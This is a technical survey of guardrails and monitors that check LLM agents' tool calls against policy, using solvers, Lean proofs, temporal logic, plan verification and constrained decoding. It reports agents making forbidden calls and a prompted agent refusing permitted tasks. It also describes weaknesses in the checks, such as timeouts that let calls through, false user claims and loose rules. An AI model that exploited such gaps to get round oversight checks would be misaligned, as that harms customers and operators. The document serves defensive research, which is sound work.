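| To PayPal, all facts known | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Block |
| To a gift card, owner missing | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Block |
| Any refund, facts contradict each other | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Block |

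The solver fills in a missing owner with any value that fits the question, as it did with the missing payment method in the introductory example, so a check that used only the first question would allow the gift-card refund. A check that used only the second question would fail when facts contradict each other. If the database adapter returned two different original payment methods for one order, no values would fit any question about that order, and the check would permit every refund for it. The safest design uses both questions and allows the call only when the answers match the first row.

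### "Unknown" and timeouts

A solver can also return "unknown", which means it stopped without deciding. It may have reached a time limit, or the formula may belong to a class that no procedure can always decide, such as formulas that multiply whole-number variables together. Winston and colleagues specify what their system does after "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" but not after "unknown".

"Unknown" should block a refund because the check is meant to establish that the refund is permitted, and it hasn't. If "unknown" let the call through, anyone who could make the formula hard enough could bypass the check, perhaps by returning thousands of items in one request. It is easy to write code that allows this by mistake, because a program that asks the first question and blocks only on "unsatisfiable" permits the call whenever the solver times out. The code should instead list the answers that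 permit a call and block on all others. Some legitimate refunds will then have to wait for a retry or a person.

In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), "unknown" means that an input is missing. The verifiers follow a model's reasoning as it is written and return "unknown" when the text doesn't yet contain the values they need. Under the paper's definition of compliance, only "false" counts as a violation. This rule makes sense in the middle of the reasoning, since a missing order number may appear in the next sentence. It would be a poor rule for a refund that is about to run, because the check has to be made with the facts available.

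### When a solver is worth using

Ordinary code is enough for Rule B when all the facts are known, but some rules require the check to find values instead of testing them. Suppose a customer paid for a $120 order with $60 from a credit card and $60 from a gift card. The shop has three rules: no payment method may receive more than it was charged, gift cards may receive at most $50 per order, and the parts of a refund must add up to the full amount. If the agent proposes refunding $60 to each card, ordinary code rejects the split because of the gift-card limit. The agent might then try $70 to the credit card and $50 to the gift card, which gives the credit card more than it was charged. A solver that treats the two amounts as unknowns can show that no split works, because the credit card can receive at most $60 and the gift card at most $50, for a total of $110. Someone at the shop then has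 to change a rule or make an exception.

Solvers can also handle quantifiers, which express statements about "every" or "some" object. A refund check seldom needs one at run time. For example, a loop can check that every returned item belongs to the order, because the call contains a finite list of items. Quantifiers are more useful when the builder tests the rules before launch and wants an answer that covers every possible order.

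### Facts taken from the conversation

Winston and colleagues tested solver checks on the airline part of *τ²-Bench*, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the customer. For each tool, an expert listed the variables the check needs and the predicate that must hold. Whenever the agent proposed a call, GPT-4o read the conversation and the call's arguments and filled in the variables. The solver Z3 then tested whether these values were compatible with the policy. If they weren't, the system blocked the call and gave the agent the smallest set of conflicting statements as an explanation.

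They ran each of the 50 tasks four times. The check reduced the share of invalid calls among those that write to the database from about half to 29%, but the agent also made somewhat fewer correct writes. Task success rose slightly and became more consistent. The success rate fell by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4 with the check, compared with 40% without it.

A perfect check would have stopped every forbidden call, but some of the remaining 29% may not be policy violations. The evaluation compares writes with those each task expects, so booking the wrong flight can count as invalid even if the policy permits it. Others could come from rules that were still too loose, or from values that GPT-4o got wrong. The paper doesn't separate these causes.

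If a customer falsely claims to have booked this morning and GPT-4o records this morning as the booking time, Z3 will correctly conclude from that input that the cancellation is allowed, and the airline will cancel a ticket it shouldn't. The logic is deterministic, but a language model supplies its premises, so a user's false claim can still make the check give the wrong result.

The formulas were another source of error. Winston and colleagues needed four attempts to get a usable encoding, and they repaired some loose rules after running the benchmark. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's plans. Its developers formalised the airline and retail policies in a few hours each, but they also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. Rules repaired on a set of tasks will tend to look better on those tasks than on new ones.

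### Facts taken from the database

LeanGuard, a guard by Sankar and colleagues, runs on Lean 4, a programming language also used to state and prove theorems. Its policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions. A call goes through only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no error. LeanGuard therefore blocks tools without a permit by default, whereas AgentSpec would let them run.

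The condition about errors deals with missing data. Suppose a rule forbids refunds to closed cards. If the card's status is missing and the program treats it as "not closed", the refund passes. LeanGuard instead treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard's decision agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. The proof covers every policy in their language and every history of calls. Lean checks it when someone builds the policy, so the proof doesn't delay calls. It rules out bugs in which the guard evaluates a correct rule incorrectly, but it doesn't show that the rule is correct or that the facts the guard uses are true.

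For *τ²-Bench*, the researchers wrote 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, with a language model drafting the rules and people reviewing them. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Across two versions of the guard, which differ in what they tell the agent after a refusal, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls:

| Category | Example | Calls stopped |
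|---|---|---|
| Authorisation failure | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Invalid invocation | Calling a tool that only the customer can use | 551 |
| Wrong order of steps | Acting before identifying the customer | 411 |
| Policy prohibition | Refunding to a forbidden payment method | 313 |
| Incompatible state | Returning an order that hasn't been delivered | 157 |

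Some calls belong to more than one category. Another 72 stops came from technical faults in the adapter that connects the guard to the benchmark. The refund rule stopped 65 returns, 64 of which would have passed if the agent had sent the refund to the original payment method.

The guard prevented less harm than its 1,702 stops suggest. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the runs without a guard, they found only 33 forbidden calls that had changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Many of the other forbidden calls, such as those to the customer's own tools, would have failed anyway. The count of 33 is a lower bound, because the replay couldn't establish whether customers had confirmed a change, and missing confirmations accounted for 338 of the stops.

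No forbidden call ran with the guard on, but the design guaranteed this, as in the tests by Hong and colleagues. When the guard refused calls without an explanation, it lowered success in the retail tasks from 73.9% to 65.3%. Part of the drop may come from a rule about modifying orders that is stricter than the benchmark's policy and failed 158 times.

Sankar and colleagues state that the guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the database faithfully and that every call that matters passes through the guard. The proof also doesn't cover turning a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the screen on which a customer would confirm a change, and it sometimes produced a wrong confirmation. In one case, the recorded approval left out the customer's payment limit. The guard accepted the record, as its rules required, and allowed a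 change that the customer hadn't approved in that form.

### Facts about the tools

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use answer set programming, in which a solver derives all the conclusions that follow from a set of rules and facts. Rule B might look like this:

```
deny(Call) :-
  refund(Call, Order, Method),
  not paid_with(Order, Method),
  not own_gift_card(Method).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The word `not` means that the facts give no grounds for the statement, so a missing fact counts as false. An SMT solver would allow it to be either true or false. Counting missing facts as false is safe for this rule, because a gift card that nobody has recorded leads to a denial. But it is dangerous for a rule that denies refunds to closed cards, because the rule won't deny the refund if nobody has recorded that the card is closed.

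ToolGuardian's facts describe what each tool can do. Ravindran and Deochake collected them from the tools' descriptions, system call records, trial runs in a mock environment and source code. They tested 16 tools, eight of which were malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. Without the source code, the rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, although they restricted all eight harmless tools. With the source code, the rules rejected one more malicious tool but also two harmless ones, because the code revealed powerful functions that those two tools had for legitimate reasons.

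Ravindran and Deochake then compared three ways of applying the same policy to 20 scenarios in which an agent used the tools. The answer-set rules, ordinary Python code and a language model with detailed instructions all made the right decision every time. Since the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, the perfect scores mainly confirm that each version implemented the policy as intended. The answer-set rules were no more accurate than Python, which supports using ordinary code where it can express the rule. The researchers note that deterministic rules can still give a wrong decision if a rule is wrong or a fact is missing.

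The content of the rules mattered more than the language they were written in. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the Python rules about combinations of calls, the program still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. In one such scenario, an agent reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Either call may be acceptable alone, but together they can send private data to an outside service. According to *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), most real-world policies depend on what led to an action as well as the action itself.

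## Checking the order of actions with temporal logic

Rule A depends on what the agent did earlier in the conversation, so its monitor has to store information about earlier events, and the rule's author needs a precise way to describe their order.

### Operators over a finite trace

Linear temporal logic originally described programs that run without end. A conversation with a shop ends, so rules for agents normally use a version for finite traces. Each event in the trace makes some predicates true and others false, and the operators combine these values across events:

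| Operator | Name | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p is true at this event and at every later one |
| F p | eventually | p is true at this event or at a later one |
| p U q | until | q is true at this event or a later one, and p is true at every event before that, starting from this one |
| O p | once before | p is true at this event or at an earlier one |

The result can depend on where the trace ends. "Eventually p" is false if the trace ends before p becomes true. The operator X means "at the next event", so a rule language has to choose its value at the last event, where there is no next event. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents, treats it as false there. The rule "log every refund in the next call" is then broken if the conversation ends with a refund. A weaker version of X would be true at that point, and the missing log entry would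 go unreported.

The standard finite-trace logic, as *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines it, builds everything from "next" and "until" and has no operator for the past. An engineer can still express an order of events with "until":

```
(not read_order  U  identified)  or  G (not read_order)
```

A temporal-logic rule can state that the agent reads no order until it has identified the user, or that it never reads an order at all. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a rule of this form to require a policy check before any refund. The "never" clause is easy to forget, but it is needed because "until" requires its right-hand side to happen eventually. Without that clause, a customer who asked about opening hours and left without being identified would cause a violation.

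### Rule A on a five-event trace

With "once before", Rule A is shorter. For every order o:

```
G ( read(o)  →  O identified(owner(o)) )
```

Always, if the agent reads an order, it has identified that order's owner at some earlier event. Suppose Mia Garcia contacts the shop and, after asking about her own order, asks about one that belongs to a customer named Lee. A monitor that only watches would produce this record:

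| Event | Call and result | Identified customers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user_id_by_email`: no such user | none | Open |
| 2 | `find_user_id_by_name_zip`: finds Garcia | Garcia | Open |
| 3 | `get_order_details`: Garcia's order | Garcia | Open |
| 4 | `get_order_details`: Lee's order | Garcia | Violated |
| 5 | `find_user_id_by_email`: finds Lee | Garcia, Lee | Violated |

The monitor stores only the set of identified customers and whether a violation has occurred, so it doesn't need the whole trace. The failed search in event 1 adds nobody to the set. Event 5 identifies Lee, but only after the agent has read Lee's order, so the verdict stays the same.

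A monitor in front of the tools tests event 4 before the call runs. Since Lee isn't in the set, the monitor blocks the call and leaves it out of the trace, so the verdict remains open. If the agent identifies Lee and tries again, the call passes because Rule A now holds. The retail policy also requires the agent to deny requests about other users, so the shop needs another rule that allows only one identified customer per conversation.

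The call in event 4 contains an order number but no owner, so the monitor has to look up the owner in the database before it can decide. Alternatively, it could wait for the tool's result and withhold it from the agent, as Xiao and colleagues' system can, but this works only for tools that read data.

### Satisfied, violated and still open

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) emphasises that a run in progress is only the beginning of a trace. A monitor therefore has to allow for every way the run might continue. A rule is satisfied if no continuation can break it, violated if no continuation can repair it, and open otherwise. Rule A stays open through event 3 because the agent might still read a stranger's order. If the conversation ended there, the rule would be satisfied.

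*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) divides "open" into two cases, according to what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. After event 3, Rule A is temporarily satisfied. Now take the rule that every opened case is eventually closed:

```
G ( case_opened  →  F case_closed )
```

This rule becomes temporarily violated when the agent opens a case and temporarily satisfied again when the agent closes it. The distinction helps an operator who wants a list of unfinished obligations at any moment. Once the run ends, no continuation remains, so the monitor evaluates the complete trace, as *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) notes.

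A monitor that can look up the owner can enforce Rule A before each call, because the condition concerns only the proposed call and the past. The rule about cases is a liveness rule, which requires something to happen eventually, so the monitor cannot enforce it by checking each call this way, and the rule may remain undecided until the run ends.

Developers deal with open obligations in several ways. Elkoussy and Perez evaluate them only after the run ends, not before each call. Xiao and colleagues' system sends the agent a list of pending obligations when it tries to finish, and records a failure if the agent ignores the list. Developers can also replace "eventually" with a deadline. For example, the same system supports rules that require a particular tool in the very next call, and its monitor rejects anything else. Such a rule is enforceable, but the agent can do nothing if the required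 tool is out of service.

### Comparing data between events

The introductory formula for Rule A, G (read_order → O identified), treats "identified" as a single yes-or-no value. It accepts all five events in the table above because somebody had been identified before event 4. Catching the violation requires variables that connect the customer in one event to the order in another. First-order temporal logic adds these variables, along with the quantifiers "for every" and "there is".

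The monitor needs one bit of memory for the yes-or-no version and a list of customers for the version with variables. Elkoussy and Perez handle variables by collecting the relevant values from the trace, such as every file the agent opened, and testing the formula once for each value. If there are no values, a "for every" formula is automatically true. In one of their experiments, every name in an agent's answer had to appear in some tool result. An agent that refused to answer passed, because its refusal contained no names.

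Xiao and colleagues instead store values such as the caller's identity during the run and compare each new call with them. Each comparison produces a yes or no, so the temporal formula needs no variables.

Variables also give the translator more chances to make mistakes. One formula in the retail specification in *Soteria* closely resembles Rule A. It requires the agent to have opened a user profile that lists an order before reading that order. As printed, the formula doesn't require the profile to belong to the customer who identified themselves. An agent that opened Lee's profile at Garcia's request could read Lee's order without breaking the rule, and none of the other 32 retail formulas restricts which profiles the agent may open.

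### One specification for scoring, gating and training

AgentLTL uses one set of rules for three purposes. After a run, a program computes a compliance score, which is the total weight of the rules the run followed divided by the total weight of all the rules. During a run, the program adds each proposed call to the trace so far and refuses the call if the resulting trace definitely breaks a rule. In training, the score serves as a reward.

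Elkoussy and Perez tested this on 12 procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as `tool_a`, so a model couldn't guess the procedure from the names. Seven models each made 360 runs per condition. Under "block-and-warn", the program refused a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent's next call was identical. Under "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

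Block-and-warn raised the average compliance score of five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained most, going from 0.596 to 0.867, and Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.789 to 0.961. The two models with the highest initial scores got slightly worse, with Qwen3.5-397B falling from 0.909 to 0.896 and Qwen3-Next-80B from 0.874 to 0.829. In the results table, soft-block gave three models their lowest score (four in the paper's text), because an agent can't recover from its mistakes once its run is terminated.

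Neither condition would suit the refund rule as it stands. Block-and-warn lets an agent make a forbidden refund by repeating the blocked call, although the models rarely did so. AgentLTL also defines a strict setting that halts the run immediately, but the experiments didn't include it.

Without enforcement, every model did worst on the order of its actions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls.

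Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on 300 simplified tasks. On the full benchmark, its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. It also improved on two kinds of procedure absent from its training. However, the compliance score made up only half of the reward. The other half was based on correct answers and similarity to a reference trace, so the gains can't be attributed to the temporal rules alone. The trained model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

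As defined in AgentLTL's appendix, the built-in predicate `Before` compares only the first use of one tool with the first use of another. In the five-event trace, the first search for a user precedes the first reading of an order, so `Before` is true and the check misses Lee's order. The predicate `Called` is true at every event if the tool appears anywhere in the trace, so a rule that used it to require a citation after every search would accept a citation that came before the search. Rule A would need a predicate that takes an event's position into account, which AgentLTL lets a builder supply.

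### Contracts between the agent and its environment

Some violations are caused by the agent's environment. For example, if a shop's policy service returns an invalid authorisation, an agent that relies on it may refund too much. To separate such cases from the agent's own faults, Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with two temporal formulas. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do in return, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails, the contract no longer binds the agent, and the monitor reports an environment fault.

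After every event, their system, ContrAgent, rewrites each formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Once the agent opens a case, for example, the remainder of the earlier rule becomes "eventually close this case, and keep the original rule from now on". ContrAgent therefore doesn't search the whole trace at each call, and the computation needed for a check doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. When a remainder simplifies to "false", the violation is certain. The simplification can miss some contradictions at first, so ContrAgent may report a violation later than the first event that made it unavoidable.

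The live test used SOPBench, a benchmark with written procedures for seven kinds of customer service, such as banking and hotels. It contains tasks that the procedure permits and tasks that it forbids. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
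| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompted agent refused too many permitted tasks, and it did so more often as procedures gained constraints. With ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under contracts completed all of them. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks and contracts blocked 98%, but the share of permitted tasks completed under contracts fell to 68%.

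The comparison somewhat favours the contracts, because Xiao and colleagues compiled them from the same procedures that determine which tasks are forbidden. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

The contracts did less well in a second test on SOPBench, in which Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs where various models had done something forbidden. The contracts caught 75.1% of them. Replacing the most influential predicate with its true value raised this only to 75.4%, and the researchers attribute the remaining quarter to missing rules. Predicate values are relatively easy to determine on SOPBench, since most depend only on whether the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded.

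Contracts can also be used to score completed conversations. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to recorded runs of *τ²-Bench*, leaving out every rule that depends on the shop's database. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on which of the benchmark's three domains was tested, but at least one attempt at each of those tasks broke a rule. This was mostly because nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed between 19% and 59% of tasks on all four attempts with no violation.

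### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor that checks one call at a time can let an agent reach a state where every remaining way to finish the task breaks a rule. To prevent this, Soteria has the language model write a plan and proves properties of the plan before any tool runs.

The plan is a graph. Each node is a stage of the work, and each connection between nodes performs at most one action, usually a tool call. A connection can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take it. In simplified notation, a plan for Mia Garcia's return might look like this:

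```
FIND:     user = find_user_id_by_email(email)     → PROFILE
PROFILE:  profile = get_user_details(user)        → READ
READ:     order = get_order_details(order_id)     → CHECK
CHECK:    if order.status == "delivered"          → REFUND
          otherwise                               → NOT_PERMITTED
REFUND:   return_delivered_order_items(...)       → DONE
```

Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, an automated program verifier, and tries to prove that:

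- every tool call meets the tool's stated preconditions;
- the agent can reach every stage and can't get stuck at any of them;
- every path through the plan keeps every rule of the specification.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a formula describing all the values the plan's variables could have. A guard adds its condition to the formula, and a tool call adds the tool's guarantees about its result. The verifier also keeps a log of calls that exists only inside the proof, and it checks this log against the rules at each end point.

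The plan above fails because nothing in it ensures that `order_id` is one of the orders in Garcia's profile, so the verifier can find a path on which the agent reads somebody else's order. A guard at PROFILE that continues to READ only if the profile lists the order would fix this. If CHECK had separate branches for "delivered" and "pending" and no "otherwise", the proof would fail there too, because the agent would have no branch to follow for a cancelled order. When a proof fails, the model receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times.

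The proof also covers follow-up actions, which a check before each call can't cover. One rule in the tests required the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria can prove that every successful path contains this step.

During the run, the agent sees a list of the plan's remaining steps but can still call other tools. A separate monitor therefore checks every call, planned or not, against the specification and refuses any that violate it. The monitor doesn't need a solver because all the values are known by then. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan, which would block a harmless lookup of a second order if the plan didn't include it.

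On 114 retail tasks, the researchers compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other guardrails. A run counted as a success only if it completed the task and broke no rule:

| Model | Task completed without a guardrail, violations ignored | Best success rate without Soteria | Success rate with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
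| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Much of the gain seems to come from having a plan at all. Without one, Opus made the required database change in only 57% of the tasks that needed it, and often transferred the customer to a human after gathering all the facts. Soteria cost between 1.7 and 4.3 times as much per retail task as the unguarded agent because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

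How much the proofs contribute is less clear. When the researchers added the components one at a time on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with an unverified plan committed 13 violations. Verification reduced this to 10, and reusable sub-plans raised it to 12. Violations fell to zero only when the monitor was added. A proof about a plan does little to prevent violations if the agent then departs from the plan. Over five runs on the same tasks, with three revisions allowed instead of eight, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

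On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and file tasks, Soteria reduced the share of tasks completed from 16.3% to 9.3% for Haiku and from 30.2% to 18.6% for Opus. The agents with Soteria still completed more tasks without breaking a rule, because the unguarded agents broke rules in more than half of the tasks they finished.

No run with Soteria broke the specification, but the specification is looser than the shop's policy. Soteria's version of Rule B allows any payment method from the user's profile or the retrieved order, so if Garcia has saved her PayPal account in her profile, the forbidden refund to that account satisfies the rule. The printed formula is looser still, because its second alternative only requires that the agent has looked up the order. An agent could therefore send the money to PayPal in a run with perfect conformance, unless the refund tool itself rejects the payment.

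A proof about a plan depends on the model of the environment it uses. In Soteria, that model consists of specifications of each tool's behavior, and the proof holds only if the real tools behave as specified. The monitor compares each result with the tool's specification and stops the run if they disagree, but only after the tool has acted.

### Robots and shields

Robotics researchers used temporal logic on language-model agents before it became common for tool calls. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a module for household robots. A language model translates English prohibitions into formulas, and a person who can read the logic verifies them. The formulas then become an automaton, a diagram of states in which each event moves the monitor from one state to the next. The monitor rejects any action that leads to a state from which no acceptable ending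 is reachable. The robot's model then receives an explanation, such as that the robot must enter the living room before the bathroom, and plans again.

Yang and colleagues assume that the module has perfect information about which predicates are true and how actions change them. The simulator could supply the locations and states of objects in their test homes, but a real kitchen has no such source.

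*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that a robot's rules depend on its surroundings. "Do not harm humans" can become a usable formula only when the humans' locations are known. The paper's system, RoboGuard, uses a second language model to turn general rules and a map of the robot's surroundings into formulas for the current situation. This model doesn't receive the user's messages, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. RoboGuard then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it violates them.

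In tests with attackers who tried to make the robot do harm, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the generated formulas. The proof doesn't cover dangers that the formulas leave out, which is probably why some unsafe plans were still executed.

A shield can prevent violations further in advance. Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and they stop the program from trying actions that could lead to a forbidden state. For example, a robot moving quickly towards a person hasn't hit anybody yet, and the formula alone doesn't rule out that it will stop. But if it can't brake in time, the collision is already unavoidable. A shield uses a model of the robot's motion to work out which states allow a safe continuation, and it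 blocks any action that would take the robot out of those states.

A shop's agent rarely needs this, because it can nearly always obey a prohibition by doing nothing. It matters when an action creates an obligation that the agent may be unable to meet, such as opening a case that only a manager can close. A shield would stop the agent from opening the case when no manager is available, provided its model includes the managers' working hours.

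## Enforcing rules while the model generates

Constrained generation limits what the model can write, so it acts before a tool call is finished. A check on a finished call can only accept or refuse it. If the check refuses a call, for example because it would send a refund to PayPal, the model has to write another one.

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of characters. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the runtime turns the scores into probabilities:

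```
p(v) = exp(score(v)) / (sum of exp(score(w)) over all tokens w)
```

The runtime picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A constrained decoder forbids a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero and raises the other probabilities in proportion. A mask records which tokens are allowed at each step.

A mask rules out tokens altogether, whereas a prompt only shifts their probabilities. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes masking as a guarantee about what the decoder can emit, regardless of the probabilities the model assigns.

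### Computing the mask

The runtime usually computes the mask from a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. A grammar for tool calls might require a tool name followed by a list of arguments, each with a name and a value. A parser tracks the text's position in the grammar, and the mask keeps a token only if the text with that token added could still be completed into a well-formed string. For simple patterns, such as an order number made of "#W" followed by seven digits, an automaton can replace the parser.

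The model's tokens rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that one token may cover several symbols or only part of one. For example, a single token might contain the end of an argument's name, a colon and the start of its value, and the parser has to check all three. Engines such as XGrammar and llguidance do this efficiently when the grammar stays fixed.

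A grammar of this kind checks only syntax. It can ensure that an order number has the right form, but not that the order exists or belongs to Mia Garcia. It also doesn't ensure that the model finishes the call.

However, a builder can add facts to the grammar. Once the agent has read Garcia's profile and order, the runtime could list the payment methods that Rule B allows and accept only those. But the permitted methods depend on the order, and the model may write the order number and the payment method in the same call. The runtime would then have to look up the order and change the grammar halfway through the call. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies this case, where new grammar rules arrive after the parser has processed part of the text under the old ones.

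### How a mask distorts the choice

Masking can change which of the valid outputs the model tends to choose. Suppose Garcia paid by credit card, has one gift card of her own, and has also mentioned a friend's gift card. The model writes the payment method in two parts, first the type and then the number, with these made-up probabilities:

| Payment method | Type | Number, given the type | Both parts |
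|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal account | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Friend's gift card | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Garcia's gift card | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Original credit card | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Rule B allows only the last two, which have a combined probability of 0.23. If the runtime let the model write complete answers and kept only the valid ones, 87% of the kept answers (0.20/0.23) would be the credit card and 13% would be Garcia's gift card.

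A mask works one step at a time. At the first step it removes PayPal, which leaves "gift card" with 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and "credit card" with 40%. If the model writes "gift card", the mask then removes the friend's card, leaving only Garcia's own. The refund therefore goes to her gift card 60% of the time and to her credit card 40%. Both outcomes satisfy Rule B, so a measure of conformance can't detect that Garcia is much more likely to be refunded to her gift card than the model's own probabilities would suggest.

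The distortion arises because a mask keeps any token that has a valid completion, however unlikely the model is to write that completion. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that avoiding this would require weighting each token by the probability that the model would then produce a valid output. *GrammarRL* (2026) says that calculating this probability exactly is generally impractical, because the calculation has to account for all the valid continuations. It instead trains the model with the mask on, rewarding it for the outputs that masked generation produces.

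A mask can also lead to a dead end. Suppose Garcia has no gift card, but the mask checks only that the payment method starts with a permitted type. The model has a 60% chance of writing "gift card". If it does, the mask must remove every number at the next step, which leaves no token to choose, and the decoder must go back or give up. An exact mask would have removed "gift card" at the first step because no valid completion follows it. Even an exact grammar mask can fail if the output has a maximum length, because the model may run out of tokens before it reaches a valid ending.

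### Searching with an automaton

*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) addresses dead ends by calculating how far each partial output is from a valid ending. It translates a formula in finite-trace temporal logic into an automaton and finds the shortest route, in tokens, from each state to an accepting one.

In their example, a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Politician" takes three tokens, while "cat" and the end marker take one each, so the distance at the start is five. After "politician" is generated, the distance is two. If a state can't reach a valid ending, its distance is infinite.

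The automaton then guides a beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the best ones after each step. TRIDENT drops any output whose distance exceeds the number of tokens left. It also raises the scores of tokens that lead toward a valid ending, by an amount that depends on

```
α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × min(1, (distance / tokens left)^γ)
```

With α_min = 0.5 and γ = 1, an output at distance five has an α of 0.6 when 25 tokens are left and 1.0 when five are left. The rule therefore constrains the model little at first and more as the token limit approaches. At the end, the search ranks the surviving outputs by the model's probabilities.

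Collura and colleagues prove that the search finds a valid output whenever one fits within the limit, but they don't claim that it finds the most probable one. The automaton can also be exponentially larger than the formula it is translated from, although the translation happens only once, before generation.

TRIDENT was tested on sentences that had to contain given words in a given order. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied every constraint, while GPT-4 satisfied 83.3% and OpenAI's o1 99.8%, though both are now old models. Sentence quality was similar, with Llama ahead on two of four measures. With 64 parallel outputs, TRIDENT took 4.42 seconds per sentence, while Ctrl-G, an earlier method that also uses automata, took 8.05.

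This approach is harder to apply to Rule A. Writing "cat" in a sentence makes the predicate "cat has appeared" true, but writing a call to `find_user_id_by_email` doesn't identify anyone, because that depends on the call's result. A beam search would have to run the call in every parallel output to learn whether it succeeded, which is acceptable for a lookup but not for a refund. An automaton can still guide the text within one call, provided the runtime updates the automaton's state when each result arrives.

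In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that existing methods assume formulas refer directly to tokens, whereas the rules for an agent that moves through an environment refer to states and actions that span several tokens. They instead encourage compliance, without enforcing it, through a training penalty that grows as the model becomes less likely to satisfy the formula.

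### A solver inside the decoder

Grammars and small automata handle arithmetic poorly. In *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) therefore call an SMT solver during generation. Their system, NetNomos, produces network data, such as estimates of the traffic in each millisecond when only the total over a longer period is known. It learns rules from real measurements, uses a language model to discard the meaningless ones, and enforces the rest with the solver.

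Suppose a model has to write five traffic values that add up to 100. No value may exceed the link's capacity of 60, and because the network reported congestion, at least one value must reach 30, which is half the capacity. The model has already written 20, 15 and 25, which leaves 40 for the last two values. Since none has reached 30 yet, one of those two must. The solver computes that the fourth value can be from 0 to 10 or from 30 to 40. A fourth value of 20, for example, would make the fifth 20 as well, which would break the congestion rule. If the model writes 34, the fifth value can only be 6.

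The decoder has to turn such ranges into masks. An ordinary vocabulary may contain "062" as a single token, which makes it hard to permit one number and forbid another. NetNomos avoids this by having the model write numbers one digit at a time and categories, such as protocol names, as single tokens. In the example, the fourth value may still start with 2, but only if the number ends there.

Hè and colleagues tested NetNomos with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The output broke no benchmark rules on three of four datasets. It broke some on the fourth, an archive of internet traffic called MAWI, possibly because the learning stage had missed six of the benchmark's rules. Enforcement made generation about five times slower.

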